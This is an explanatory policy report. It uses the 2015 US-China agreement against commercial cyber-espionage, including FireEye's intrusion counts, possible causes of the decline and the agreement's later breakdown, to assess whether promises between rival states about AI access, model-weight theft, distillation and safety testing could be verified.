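# What the record of cyber-espionage agreements predicts for AI commitments between rivals

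## What do these promises cover, and what would it mean to verify one?

Since 2013, governments that spy on one another have also made public promises about how they will behave in cyberspace. In the best known, from September 2015, the United States and China renounced hacking for commercial gain. That year a group of government experts at the United Nations also recommended eleven standards of conduct for all states. Neither promise is legally binding, and neither gives anyone the right to inspect another state's computers. Similar promises are now under discussion about who may use advanced artificial intelligence, whether rivals may copy it, and how its developers should test it. The cyber promises are a useful precedent because they involve many of the same rivals, and because in both cases software is easy to copy and hard to monitor.

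### Espionage and attack

The US National Research Council, in *At the Nexus of Cybersecurity and Public Policy* (2014), classified hostile operations by their outcome. A "cyber exploitation" copies information the intruder has no right to have. A "cyberattack" disables a system, or damages the information on it or any machinery it controls. Cyber exploitation by a state is usually called cyber-espionage.

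An example of espionage is the work of Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese hackers who entered the networks of American telephone companies, including Verizon and AT&T, and collected information about their users. An example of an attack occurred in Poland on 29 December 2025, when intruders tried to wreck equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, judged the aim "purely destructive" and compared it to arson. Security software blocked the data-wiping program at the heating plant, and the attack did not interrupt the supply of heat or electricity.

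The distinction is harder to apply when an intrusion is first discovered. Spies and saboteurs break in by the same methods, as the National Research Council pointed out, and one operation can include both spying and sabotage. At the Polish heating plant, the intruders spent a long time inside the network stealing operational information before they tried to destroy anything. If the plant's engineers had found them a month earlier, the intrusion would have looked like espionage. Brown (2015) noted that the victim of an intrusion often cannot tell spying from preparation for a military attack.

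Sometimes the choice of target reveals the purpose. Another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, kept access to the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications operators, in some cases for at least five years. US agencies concluded, in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, that this behavior did not fit traditional espionage and the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. That was a judgment about intentions, since Volt Typhoon had not yet disrupted anything. A promise that forbids only attacks would therefore leave room to argue about whether the group had broken it.

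### Commercial and political espionage

In the 2015 agreement, both governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage, as Segal reports in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*. The promise did not cover spying for reasons of state.

The promise did not cover thefts like that of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which American officials discovered in 2015. The hackers took data on 22 million people. The Obama administration treated this as legitimate political espionage, and James Clapper, then head of US intelligence, expressed grudging admiration for the Chinese. *A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025) describes espionage for national security as something states, including the United States, implicitly accept from one another. Security firms also reported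 intrusions into pharmaceutical companies three weeks after the agreement. These would count as commercial espionage only if the intruders meant to give drug research to a competing company.

That "if" makes compliance hard to check. The United States had already adopted the same distinction for its own agencies. The White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014) let them collect foreign trade secrets to protect national security, but not to give American companies a competitive advantage. A footnote added that looking for trade violations, sanctions violations or a foreign government's influence did not count as competitive advantage. The White House's *Executive Order 14086* (2022) kept the basic rule. An American agency could therefore copy a foreign company's contracts to look for sanctions violations, but it would break the rules if it passed them to an American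 competitor. The foreign company would find identical traces in its network either way, because the difference lies in what the agency does with the contracts later, which the company cannot see.

### Why international law does not settle the question

Most countries punish foreign spies under their own criminal law. International law has no equally clear prohibition. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study by legal experts of how existing law applies to cyber operations, concluded that peacetime cyber-espionage "does not per se violate international law", although the method used might. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, an entry in a legal handbook from the NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Tallinn, sets out that position along with the views of governments. The US Defense Department's argument, from 2020, is short. No treaty bans espionage, and states practice it so widely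 that no customary rule against it can exist. (Customary law arises when states follow a practice consistently and do so out of a sense of legal duty.)

Other governments disagree. In 2024 the African Union, on behalf of its 55 members, said that a state violates another's sovereignty by copying data from servers on the other's territory, even if this causes no damage. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (Terry, 2024) defends this view with an analogy to aircraft. An unauthorized flight over another country is unlawful even if it harms nothing, and American officials said the same about the Chinese surveillance balloon of 2023. Austria has since moved in the same direction, and its position includes industrial espionage against companies, according to Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law*. Canada and New Zealand side with the United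 States.

The sovereignty argument is coherent, but the conduct of its likely supporters makes it a weaker guide to how states behave. China has argued publicly that no state should engage in cyber-espionage. Terry counts both China and Russia as likely supporters of the strict view, but notes that both run massive espionage operations.

Neither side of this dispute helps much with the 2015 promise, because general international law does not treat commercial espionage as a separate category. Only the promise distinguishes stealing for a company from stealing for a ministry. The prevailing opinion, according to CCDCOE, is that no customary ban on commercial espionage has formed. Lawyers also disagree about whether the World Trade Organization's intellectual property rules protect trade secrets against a foreign state.

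### Treaties, political commitments and norms

A treaty creates legal obligations. Under the US rule in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, an arrangement counts as an international agreement only if the parties intend to bind themselves legally and not just politically.

A political commitment, such as the 2015 agreement, is a public promise between governments that creates no legal duty. Such commitments are now common in American diplomacy. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists among recent examples a memorandum with Iran signed in June 2026 and an understanding on the military use of AI. For every non-binding instrument on which it has published its legal reasoning, the State Department has relied on the president's own constitutional authority. A president can therefore make such a promise quickly, and a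 successor can presumably drop it as quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* notes that non-binding instruments may still create moral and political incentives to comply.

A norm is a shared expectation about how states in general should behave. The eleven UN norms are voluntary expectations of this kind. The General Assembly agreed by consensus that states should be guided by the report that contained them, according to the United Nations' *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report*. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that diplomats still mix voluntary expectations with binding rules when they discuss state behavior online. A commitment between two governments can also come to look like a norm. Two months after the American and Chinese presidents renounced commercial hacking, the G20 countries accepted the same principle.

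Whether an agreement is legally binding is separate from whether it provides for inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty with no inspectors, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment with many.

### Detection, attribution and verification

Suppose a wind turbine maker's blade designs are all still in place, but its network logs show that someone copied forty gigabytes of them to a rented server abroad one night. The company has detected a theft, but it doesn't know who the thief was.

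Some months later, investigators establish that a competitor in another country paid for the server, and that its newest blade reproduces a measuring error from the copied drawings. They can now attribute the theft to a company, but they still do not know whether the competitor's government ordered the operation, quietly approved of it, or learned about it only afterward. A promise worded like the one from 2015 covers what a government conducts or "knowingly" supports, so whether it was broken depends on the government's role. If the competitor acted alone, its government has kept its word, and sanctions against that government would be a false alarm.

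Verification would require a procedure that both governments had accepted in advance. Inspectors might have the right to read the server's records, question the competitor's engineers, and see what instructions the intelligence services had given. Such a procedure could expose a guilty government and also clear an innocent one, which detection by the victim can rarely do. But an intelligence service is very unlikely to open those files to an adversary. The 2015 agreement did include a hotline and a promise of timely answers to requests for help with cybercrime investigations, but it gave the injured side no way to check those answers.

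Attribution is difficult even when the damage is obvious. CERT Polska compared the servers, routers and traffic patterns used in the Polish attacks with those of known groups, and found a close match with one called Static Tundra. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this group has links to Russia's Federal Security Service, but also that two private security firms, ESET and Dragos, had attributed the activity with moderate confidence to a different group.

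### Three promises about AI

An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned during training. The weights are stored in files, so anyone who copies the files has the model. Stealing weights is therefore a familiar kind of cyber-espionage with an unusually valuable target.

A competitor can also take much of a model's ability without touching its weights, by using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. For example, a small company that wants a system to answer tax questions could send a hundred thousand of them to a powerful model, save the replies, and train its own cheaper model to give similar ones. The new model will be good at tax but may be poor at everything else, since it learned only from those replies. AI developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions for customers. Distillation becomes model extraction when a competitor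 does it without permission, for example through accounts opened under false names. The competitor doesn't need to break into anything, because the stronger model's owner is sending the answers to what appears to be a customer. It is debatable whether the word "theft" in the 2015 agreement would cover this.

Three kinds of commitment are at issue between rivals, and a breach of each would be visible to different people. An access commitment concerns who may use a model, and for what. A model clause might read:

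> Each government will ensure that developers on its territory supply their most capable models only to customers whose identities they have checked, and never for use in cyberattacks.

The public could detect some breaches of this promise. For example, a journalist or a foreign official could try to open an account under an invented name and publish the result. Misuse by an approved customer would be much harder to see, and if a government ran a model on its own machines for its own hackers, only that government would know.

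An extraction commitment would protect the models themselves:

> Neither government will conduct or knowingly support the theft of the other country's AI model weights or the distillation of its models without permission.

The victim is best placed to detect distillation, because anyone who distills a model through its owner's service has to send every question to the owner's computers. A single question looks harmless, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the signs of a campaign, which are tens of thousands of variations on one request, spread over hundreds of coordinated accounts. The company used such evidence to trace campaigns to three Chinese laboratories. The evidence linked the campaigns to companies but left the government's role open, as in the turbine case. Theft of weights is harder to notice because the original files stay in place.

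The third kind, an evaluation commitment, covers testing:

> Each government will ensure that developers on its territory test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before using or releasing them, and will promptly inform the other government of any they find.

Usually only the violator could see a breach of this clause. Skipped tests and withheld alarming results leave no trace outside the laboratory. The public might learn of the danger if a released model did something harmful, but probably not if the company kept the model internal. The government making the promise may also be poorly informed. Executive Order 14409, issued in the United States in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would disclose their models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A government that depends on voluntary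 disclosure at home would be promising a rival information that it might never receive itself.

None of these clauses provides for inspectors, so a government can check a rival's compliance only through what its own agencies and companies happen to notice. The question is how far it can rely on the rival's word under those conditions, which is narrower than whether AI agreements can work in general. The cyber record offers only a partial answer because it consists largely of breaches that somebody found. Any count of violations is therefore a minimum, and a falling count may mean that hackers have stopped or that they have become harder to catch.

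## Did the 2015 US-China agreement reduce commercial hacking?

Security firms detected far fewer Chinese break-ins at foreign companies in 2016 than in 2014. Most of the decline came before the United States and China announced their agreement on 25 September 2015, so the agreement cannot have started the decline, though it may have helped keep the numbers low afterward.

### What the two governments promised

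Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced the agreement during Xi's state visit to Washington. In *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*, McConnell noted that the two governments issued parallel statements and judged that these introduced no new policy.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) describe the hacking commitment in almost the same words. Both governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer, including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The commitment covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

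A Chinese ministry would break its 2015 promise if its hackers copied the plans for a new engine from an American aircraft manufacturer to help a Chinese company sell airliners. The promise does not cover the same theft if the ministry wants a better fighter jet, and it does not cover an employee who carries the plans out on paper.

The clause has no geographical limit, so read literally, it forbids China to steal from a German chemical company for commercial gain, as well as from an American one.

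Xi described the promise more loosely in public. In the USC US-China Institute's transcript, *Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, Joint Press Conference, September 25, 2015* (2015), his interpreter left out the commercial test and spoke only of online theft of intellectual property. Xi had also told Obama that, with 1.3 billion people, he could not guarantee the behavior of everyone on Chinese soil. Obama accepted this because he could not vouch for every American either. An intrusion from a Chinese address therefore did not prove that China had broken the agreement.

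The Chinese list repeats the ban in its section on trade, where it covers misappropriation by any method. The section also says that states and companies should not illegally exploit "technology and commercial advantages" for gain. This wording is vague, but it fits a Chinese complaint at the time about US dominance in computing.

The rest of the agreement concerned cooperation. Each side promised timely answers when the other asked for information about malicious activity. Each would investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and report on its progress, as far as its own laws allowed. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of the answers, and the two sides would handle disputes over particular requests through a hotline. The Chinese delegation would include the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, so an agency that might itself be under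 suspicion would help review the answers.

The two countries set up most of these arrangements. Segal, in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, counts two rounds of talks by mid-2016, which produced guidelines for requests. In August 2016 China's Ministry of Public Security reported that the hotline was working.

In December 2015 China announced that it had arrested the hackers who stole records from the US personnel office, and described the theft as an ordinary crime. *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua, 2017), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis reassessing China's compliance, treats the arrests as a first sign of good faith. They may have been, but American officials had regarded the theft as state espionage, and the agreement gave them no right to question the suspects.

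### The pressure before the agreement

In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, published evidence that a Chinese army unit, Unit 61398, had spent years stealing from foreign companies. Obama prepared to raise the subject with Xi at a summit that June. At the same time Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of American electronic spying. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), the main study of Chinese hacking in this period, argues that the leaks quickly cost the American campaign its momentum. (FireEye, another security company, had by then bought Mandiant.)

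The campaign resumed in May 2014, when the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against five officers of Unit 61398. The indictment accused three of them of hacking American organizations and the other two of supporting them, for instance by managing internet domain accounts. AIST's *U.S. Charges Chinese Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations, Labor Organization* lists the victims as Westinghouse, U.S. Steel, Alcoa, Allegheny Technologies, solar manufacturer SolarWorld's American subsidiaries, and the steelworkers' union. The 31 counts covered 2006 to 2014.

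The Justice Department had never before indicted state-sponsored hackers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* describes the case as part of an effort to define an international norm against commercial spying. China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) reports that Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution wondered whether the indictment was "a very sophisticated form of legal PR".

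In April 2015 Obama declared a national emergency over malicious hacking and gave the government power to freeze the property of those responsible. The personnel-office breach was discovered after that. Days before the agreement, the administration acknowledged that the hackers had also taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million federal employees, though The Washington Times (2015) noted that the administration had still not formally named China as the culprit. The breach was political espionage, but it made Chinese hacking in general a more urgent issue in Washington.

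By late August newspapers were reporting that the administration had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* records that on 16 September Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop". Xi arrived in Seattle the following week and, according to the law firm King & Spalding, gave a speech there resisting the accusation that China sponsored hacking. Three days later he made the promise. Obama withdrew nothing in return, telling reporters that the question now was whether "words [are] followed by actions" and that he could still impose sanctions for both past and future thefts.

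### China's view of the distinction

Chinese officials and state media rejected the portrayal of China as the culprit. The day after the 2014 indictment, China's Foreign Ministry called the country a victim of "severe U.S. cyber theft, wiretapping and surveillance activities", in a statement that Chua quotes. The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, wrote that Snowden's disclosures had shown American "hypocrisy and arrogance".

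The complaint had some merit. The United States had very capable intelligence agencies and many of the companies most worth stealing from. A rule that allowed spying on governments but prohibited stealing for companies protected both advantages. Obama said in September 2015 that his government did not engage in commercial espionage, so by its own account the United States was promising only to continue as before, while China was being asked to give something up. MIT Technology Review observed that few other countries would recognize the distinction between the two kinds of spying.

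The rule could still serve Chinese interests. FireEye argued in The Cipher Brief in 2017 that China had ambitions in communications technology and genetics, and so wanted other countries to respect its patents. The company also pointed to the Soviet Union, which had stolen Western technology for decades without catching up. These arguments help explain why China might have accepted the rule, but they don't show whether China followed it.

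### FireEye's count

FireEye's analysts reviewed the activity of 72 groups that they believed worked from China or served the Chinese state. They found 262 compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on networks in the United States and 80 on networks in 25 other countries.

The analysts counted a successful remote entry into a victim's network as a compromise, even if the intruder took nothing. They excluded automated attacks because they wanted cases with an "actual person behind the keyboard", as one of them explained in CyberScoop's *Experts*.

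The company plotted the compromises by month, from February 2013 to May 2016. Its graph shows every intrusion that was active in a given month, so an intrusion that lasted from January to June is counted six times. This is why the graph stands at around 60 for much of 2013, even though 262 compromises over 40 months averages fewer than seven new ones a month.

The number of active intrusions can therefore fall either because hackers break in less often or because victims expel them sooner. If hackers break into five new companies every month and stay in each for a year, sixty intrusions will be active at any time. If victims start expelling them after two months, the number drops to ten, even though hackers break in just as often. FireEye did not publish separate figures for new intrusions and how long intrusions lasted, so better defense may account for some of the decline.

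The count stayed high until the spring of 2014, and FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of that year, more than a year before the agreement. The decline was uneven. Chua, who estimated the monthly values from the published graph, found only one long run of consecutive falls, from August to December 2014. Another steep drop came in the summer of 2015, shortly before Xi's visit. The number of groups fell too. FireEye had tracked 60 to 70 active groups in 2013, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Between September 2015 and June 2016, it saw only 13 break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

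FireEye learned of these intrusions from the breaches it investigated, the networks it monitored for clients, and the security products it had sold. Weedon (2015), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, reported that the company had 3,100 customers in 67 countries. Most of the data came from businesses. FireEye could miss an intrusion into a government office or a business that relied on a competitor. It could also miss hackers it had not yet linked to any of the 72 groups.

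The report's figures for early 2016 were also bound to be incomplete, because it was published that June and victims often discover an intrusion months after it begins. Victims had well over a year to discover intrusions from 2014, so this delay can't explain much of that year's decline.

Most importantly, the graph counts all successful intrusions, whatever their purpose, not just the theft for commercial advantage that the two presidents renounced. FireEye often saw hackers steal information, such as navigation technology, that could be useful to both an army and a company, and it could not see who eventually used the data.

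### Why the published figures differ

Some accounts of FireEye's study report that Chinese hacking halved, others that it fell by 80% or 90%, and others that it almost stopped. All can be correct because they compare different months.

| Period | Start | End | Fall | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to early 2015 | over 60 | just over 30 | about half | The Cipher Brief |
| February 2013 to May 2016 | 60 | under 10 | over 80% | Segal |
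| September 2013 to September 2015 | just over 70 | 10 | about 86% | MIT Technology Review |
| April 2014 to May 2016 | over 70 | under 5 | over 90% | FCW |
| September 2015 to May 2016 | 10 | 3 | 70% | Chua |

The claim that hacking almost stopped refers to the last months of the graph, when the count was about three. The two dates given for the peak, September 2013 and April 2014, could both be right if the count came close to its maximum twice.

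The table also shows how much of the decline the agreement could explain. If the count fell from about 70 to 10 before the announcement and to 3 afterward, roughly nine-tenths of the decline came before the agreement. FireEye's 2017 article gives a higher count for the start of the period after the agreement, about two dozen, but two-thirds of the decline would still have come earlier.

Other observers also saw a decline. Michael Rogers, director of the National Security Agency, testified in April 2016 that hacking from China had decreased, and John Brennan of the CIA said something similar that summer. Their statements are valuable evidence because the agencies did not rely on FireEye's customers for information. In 2017 the security company Symantec reported detecting considerably less Chinese espionage software.

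FireEye also had little to gain from reporting a decline in Chinese hacking. In August 2016, it said it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, and its executives blamed that decline.

### Intrusions after the agreement

Some hacking of companies continued. Within weeks of the announcement, CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, reported new intrusions by several Chinese groups. But in late 2016 CrowdStrike's co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch agreed that commercial espionage had decreased, and called the change "the biggest success we've had in this arena in 30 years".

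FireEye described ten incidents at companies between September 2015 and May 2016, some of which had begun earlier. In September and October 2015, for example, a group entered the network of an American aerospace company, installed a backdoor and collected passwords. Another group gathered data about navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to send it out. In the spring of 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms that made semiconductors or chemicals used to make them.

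FireEye did not report seeing business files leave a network after the agreement in any of these episodes. The semiconductor firms are the most suspicious case, and one of the analysts told CyberScoop that the intruders there aimed to steal intellectual property. At other companies, a political motive was at least as likely. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that two American firms hacked in 2016 had government contracts, so the intruders may have been looking for military information.

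The ten episodes do not prove a violation, but they do not show compliance either, because a hacker who installs a backdoor may intend to use it later. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2016 that the government was not ready to declare China fully compliant.

### The Naval Postgraduate School reassessment

Chua concluded that the agreement accelerated and stabilized a decline in intrusions that had already begun. The claim of acceleration depends on measuring the decline in percentages. By Chua's estimate, the count fell from 35 to 15 (57%) in the nine months before the agreement and from 10 to 3 (70%) in the nine months that began with it. In absolute terms, the earlier fall was almost three times as large. Two more intrusions in May 2016 would have reduced the later percentage to 50%.

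The evidence of stability is also weak. Chua found that the count varied much less from month to month after September 2015, but a count that has fallen below ten has little room to vary, whatever caused the fall.

Chua also examined Hackmageddon, a public log of cyberattacks around the world, which recorded an average of 73 attacks a month in 2014, 85 in 2015 and 89 in 2016. The slower growth in 2016 is consistent with Chinese restraint, but the totals do not separate Chinese attacks from the rest, and Chua acknowledged the uncertainty.

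The second was a set of 16 attacks on American targets that investigators had linked to China. Chua scored each from 1 to 100 on criteria that the legal scholar Michael Schmitt had devised for a different purpose, deciding when a cyberattack amounts to a use of force. The scores for damage declined slowly over the years. Chua also read a fall in another score as a worrying move toward civilian targets, but civilian targets score higher on the thesis's own scale, so the fall should indicate a move away from them. Neither trend is strong evidence, because there were only 16 cases and the scores were subjective.

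The thesis is more useful for its evidence about hacking methods, which bears on whether the Chinese groups had merely become harder to see.

### What caused the decline?

An agreement can change behavior before it is announced, because the parties prepare for it. This might explain the steep drop in hacking in the summer of 2015. FireEye suggested that the hackers may have held back to spare Xi bad publicity during his visit, but then hacking should have picked up again once he was home, and the count stayed low into 2017. That is the best evidence that the agreement mattered. FireEye, however, thought the agreement had "locked in" an existing trend, and that China had given up only what it no longer wanted to do.

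American pressure fits the earlier dates better. The decline began within weeks or months of the May 2014 indictment, and the drop of summer 2015 coincided with the threat of sanctions. Matt Tait, a security analyst, marked American punitive measures on FireEye's graph, and the main turning points lined up with them. Mandiant's founder, Kevin Mandia, credited the indictment, the threatened sanctions and his own company's 2013 report. The report's effect is doubtful. More than a year after it appeared, over 70 intrusions were still active, so embarrassment without a threat of punishment seems to have achieved little.

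Chua objected that the count kept falling in 2016, when the United States took no new punitive action. But the power to impose sanctions remained in force, and Obama had said publicly that he would use it, so the threat could have worked without being carried out. The agreement's effect is also hard to separate from the threat's, because Xi may have made the promise to avoid sanctions.

A third explanation lies inside China. Xi was trying to bring the army under firmer control and to stop officers from using state resources for private business. Some of the hacking may have been business of this kind. The 2014 indictment alleged that a state-owned company had "hired" Unit 61398 to build a secret database of corporate intelligence. FireEye noted that some groups that attacked American companies also attacked Chinese ones, which is hard to explain as government policy. James Lewis of the Center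 for Strategic and International Studies told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it wanted to modernize the army and reduce corruption. On this view the end of commercial hacking was no great loss to China, but it was "a huge loss for individual companies and PLA units". (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.)

The timing of these reforms fits the decline less well. Xi began his campaign against corruption more than a year before hacking declined. The army created its new cyber command, the Strategic Support Force, on 31 December 2015, when the count had almost reached its lowest point. The campaign reached senior officers during the decline, 16 of whom were under investigation in January 2015. Internal reform probably contributed, but its dates are too spread out to explain the two steepest drops.

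The hackers may simply have become more careful. Chinese groups had been clumsy. Several groups would break into the same network without coordinating, and members of Unit 61398 logged in to their personal Facebook accounts from the army's hacking servers. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute thought China had moved from "'vacuum cleaner' espionage" to chosen targets. A group that no longer copies everything it finds will break into fewer networks and leave fewer traces. Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security, imagined Beijing telling the hackers to "cool the hot-rodding" but letting them keep stealing anything valuable if they did it less obviously.

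The evidence is mixed on whether hacking groups changed their methods after the agreement. FireEye's analysts told CyberScoop that the groups they followed were using the same tools and servers as before. Chua found the same in Symantec's 2016 account of APT3, a group that still relied on flaws in Internet Explorer and Flash, two programs already in decline. But FireEye also described a group that replaced many of its tools after a report exposed one of them in late 2014, and some of the new ones had features to evade detection. Analysts can recognize a group most easily when it keeps its old tools, so their studies are most likely to miss the groups that improved most.

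Finally, some of the hackers found other targets. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defense, nuclear and aviation industries almost tripled in the first seven months of 2016. One group, Mirage, stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics. Another stopped breaking into American organizations after 2014 and turned to targets in Taiwan, India and Japan, though it kept taking over servers in the United States, presumably to attack targets elsewhere.

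FireEye's study could have captured some of this movement, since it found compromises in Taiwan, India and Japan, but Russia is not among the 25 foreign countries in its count. Part of the apparent decline may therefore reflect hackers moving to places where FireEye had few customers. Most of the new targets were political or military, which the agreement allowed, but CrowdStrike also saw Chinese hackers in the Mongolian mining industry. One of the groups FireEye tracked attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its methods.

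The explanations are compatible. Judging by the dates, American pressure and Xi's reforms probably began the decline, and the threat of sanctions probably deepened it in 2015. The agreement then gave both governments a reason to keep the number of intrusions low. It is less certain how much commercial theft declined, because more careful hacking and a shift to new targets would have lowered FireEye's count even if China had stolen as many valuable secrets as before.

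### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be a monthly count of Chinese intrusions for each country. American indictments and sanctions should have reduced hacking in the United States more than elsewhere, while reform of the Chinese army should have reduced it everywhere. The best period for the comparison is mid-2014 to September 2015, before China made similar promises to Britain and the G20.

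Counting intrusions by sponsor would test the internal explanation. If Xi's control of the army was decisive, army units should have cut back sharply while hackers for the civilian intelligence service carried on. FireEye could not provide this count because it often could not tell how far the government directed the 72 groups it tracked, which it believed included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. It also saw no coordinated change in how the groups operated, which counts somewhat against a single order from the top.

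Researchers can use later discoveries to test the theory that hackers merely got better at hiding. If the theory is right, investigators should keep finding intrusions that began in 2015 and 2016, and the revised figures would show a smaller decline. Stolen designs might also turn up in Chinese products. If the decline was real, the revised figures for those years should stay close to the original ones.

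FireEye had the data to make two of these comparisons, since it needed a date for every compromise to draw its graph and a location to list the affected countries. But it published the monthly figures only for all countries combined.

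## How did the 2015 agreement break down?

The agreement broke down gradually. The United States and China reaffirmed it in October 2017, American trade officials accused China of violating it five months later, and by the end of 2018 other senior US officials were saying the same. But the agreement covered state-backed theft of business secrets for commercial advantage, and only some of the hacking they complained about clearly fit that description.

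### The reaffirmation and the Boyusec charges

At their first meeting, in April 2017, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on law enforcement and cybersecurity. Ministers met in Washington that October. According to the Justice Department's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*, they repeated the promise on commercial theft in full, kept the hotline, and hoped to meet again in 2018 to measure progress. Zhao (2017), in *Cybersecurity talks ramp up, show promise*, similarly reported in the state-run *China Daily* that the two governments had reassured each other they would not support such theft.

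American prosecutors already had reason to doubt this. In September a grand jury had secretly indicted three men from Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou. The Wall Street Journal's *Three From China Indicted In Hacks* (2017) reports that US officials asked China in October to help stop the company's activities, got "no meaningful response", and made the charges public in late November.

The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm* lists three victims. Starting in 2011, the hackers forwarded the email of a prominent economist at Moody's Analytics to themselves. In 2015 they took about 407 gigabytes of business data from Siemens, the German engineering company. Between December 2015 and March 2016 they stole files from Trimble, an American company that was developing more accurate positioning for mobile devices.

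The Trimble theft matters most because it began within about three months of the presidents' announcement. Prosecutors alleged that the files would have let a competitor build a similar product without spending millions of dollars on research. Few public cases come closer to meeting the commercial-advantage test. The other two cases are less useful as evidence. Prosecutors dated the Siemens theft only to 2015, so it may have come before the agreement. In the third case, the target was an economist who had advised politicians, which Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike thought hinted at a political motive.

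But the 2015 promise covered only what a government conducts or knowingly supports, and the indictment alleged no state backing. Prosecutors charged trade-secret theft rather than economic espionage, a separate crime that involves benefiting a foreign government. Private researchers had linked Boyusec to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of APT 3 threat actors* (2017) lists China as the suspected sponsor. If the researchers were right, China probably broke its promise, but the charges themselves allege only a crime by three men.

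China's embassy did not comment on the indictment and referred reporters to the summary of the October talks. That summary included a promise to answer requests for help promptly, which the Americans had just found worthless. The promise was easier to check than the ban on theft, because US officials knew whether anyone had answered their request but could not see who had used Trimble's files.

### The trade case

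In March 2018 the US Trade Representative published the results of an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair trade practices. The investigation had begun in August 2017, before the reaffirmation. Asia Times reported that hacking was one of four complaints against China. The others included rules that pushed foreign companies to hand over technology, and the systematic purchase of companies that owned it.

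The report accused China of a systematic program of intrusions into company networks, which was exactly the conduct that the 2015 promise covered. *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018) notes that the report also accused China of violating the agreement. The officials who made these accusations were building a case for tariffs, and China answered the tariffs with tariffs of its own.

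The tariffs were a poor way to enforce the promise. Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, said the administration's estimate of the harm left out cyber theft. China therefore could not tell how much tariff relief, if any, it would get by ending the hacking.

Other parts of the US government were slower to declare a violation. In July 2018, as the first tariffs took effect, the State Department told Mitchell that it was "monitoring" China's commitment and might seek more dialogue.

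That changed in November, when Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. But The Hill's *NSA official* reports his view that the agreement had "a marked effect" on Chinese behavior, and in The Himalayan Times' *US accuses China of violating bilateral anti-hacking agreement* (2018) he said that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically". C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018) quotes him as saying he had seen the behavior "erode over the past year". China's embassy did not reply to C4ISRNET's request for comment.

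Joyce is a fairly credible witness for the claims of early restraint and later decline, because he had access to classified intelligence and his praise for the agreement did not help an administration that was accusing China of cheating. But the press reports of his remarks name no victims, so outsiders could not apply the commercial-advantage test themselves.

Some of the theft that US officials publicized that autumn fell outside the promise because it did not involve hacking. They accused a Chinese chip manufacturer of recruiting people to steal information from Micron, an American competitor.

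### APT10 and the service providers

On 20 December 2018 the United States charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two alleged members of the hacking group APT10. According to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the Ministry of State Security's bureau there.

From about 2014 the group attacked managed service providers, companies that run other organizations' computer systems. The hackers first infected a provider's machines with malware disguised as operating-system files. They then stole administrators' passwords and used them to enter the networks of the provider's clients. They packed the data they wanted into encrypted archives, moved it to other computers belonging to the provider or its clients, and sent it out from there. A client that watched only its own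 connections might have seen nothing except routine traffic to its provider.

The campaign reached companies in at least 12 countries, including a global bank, a biotechnology company, a mining company and a car parts supplier. In other operations, the group stole data from NASA and the personal details of more than 100,000 members of the US Navy.

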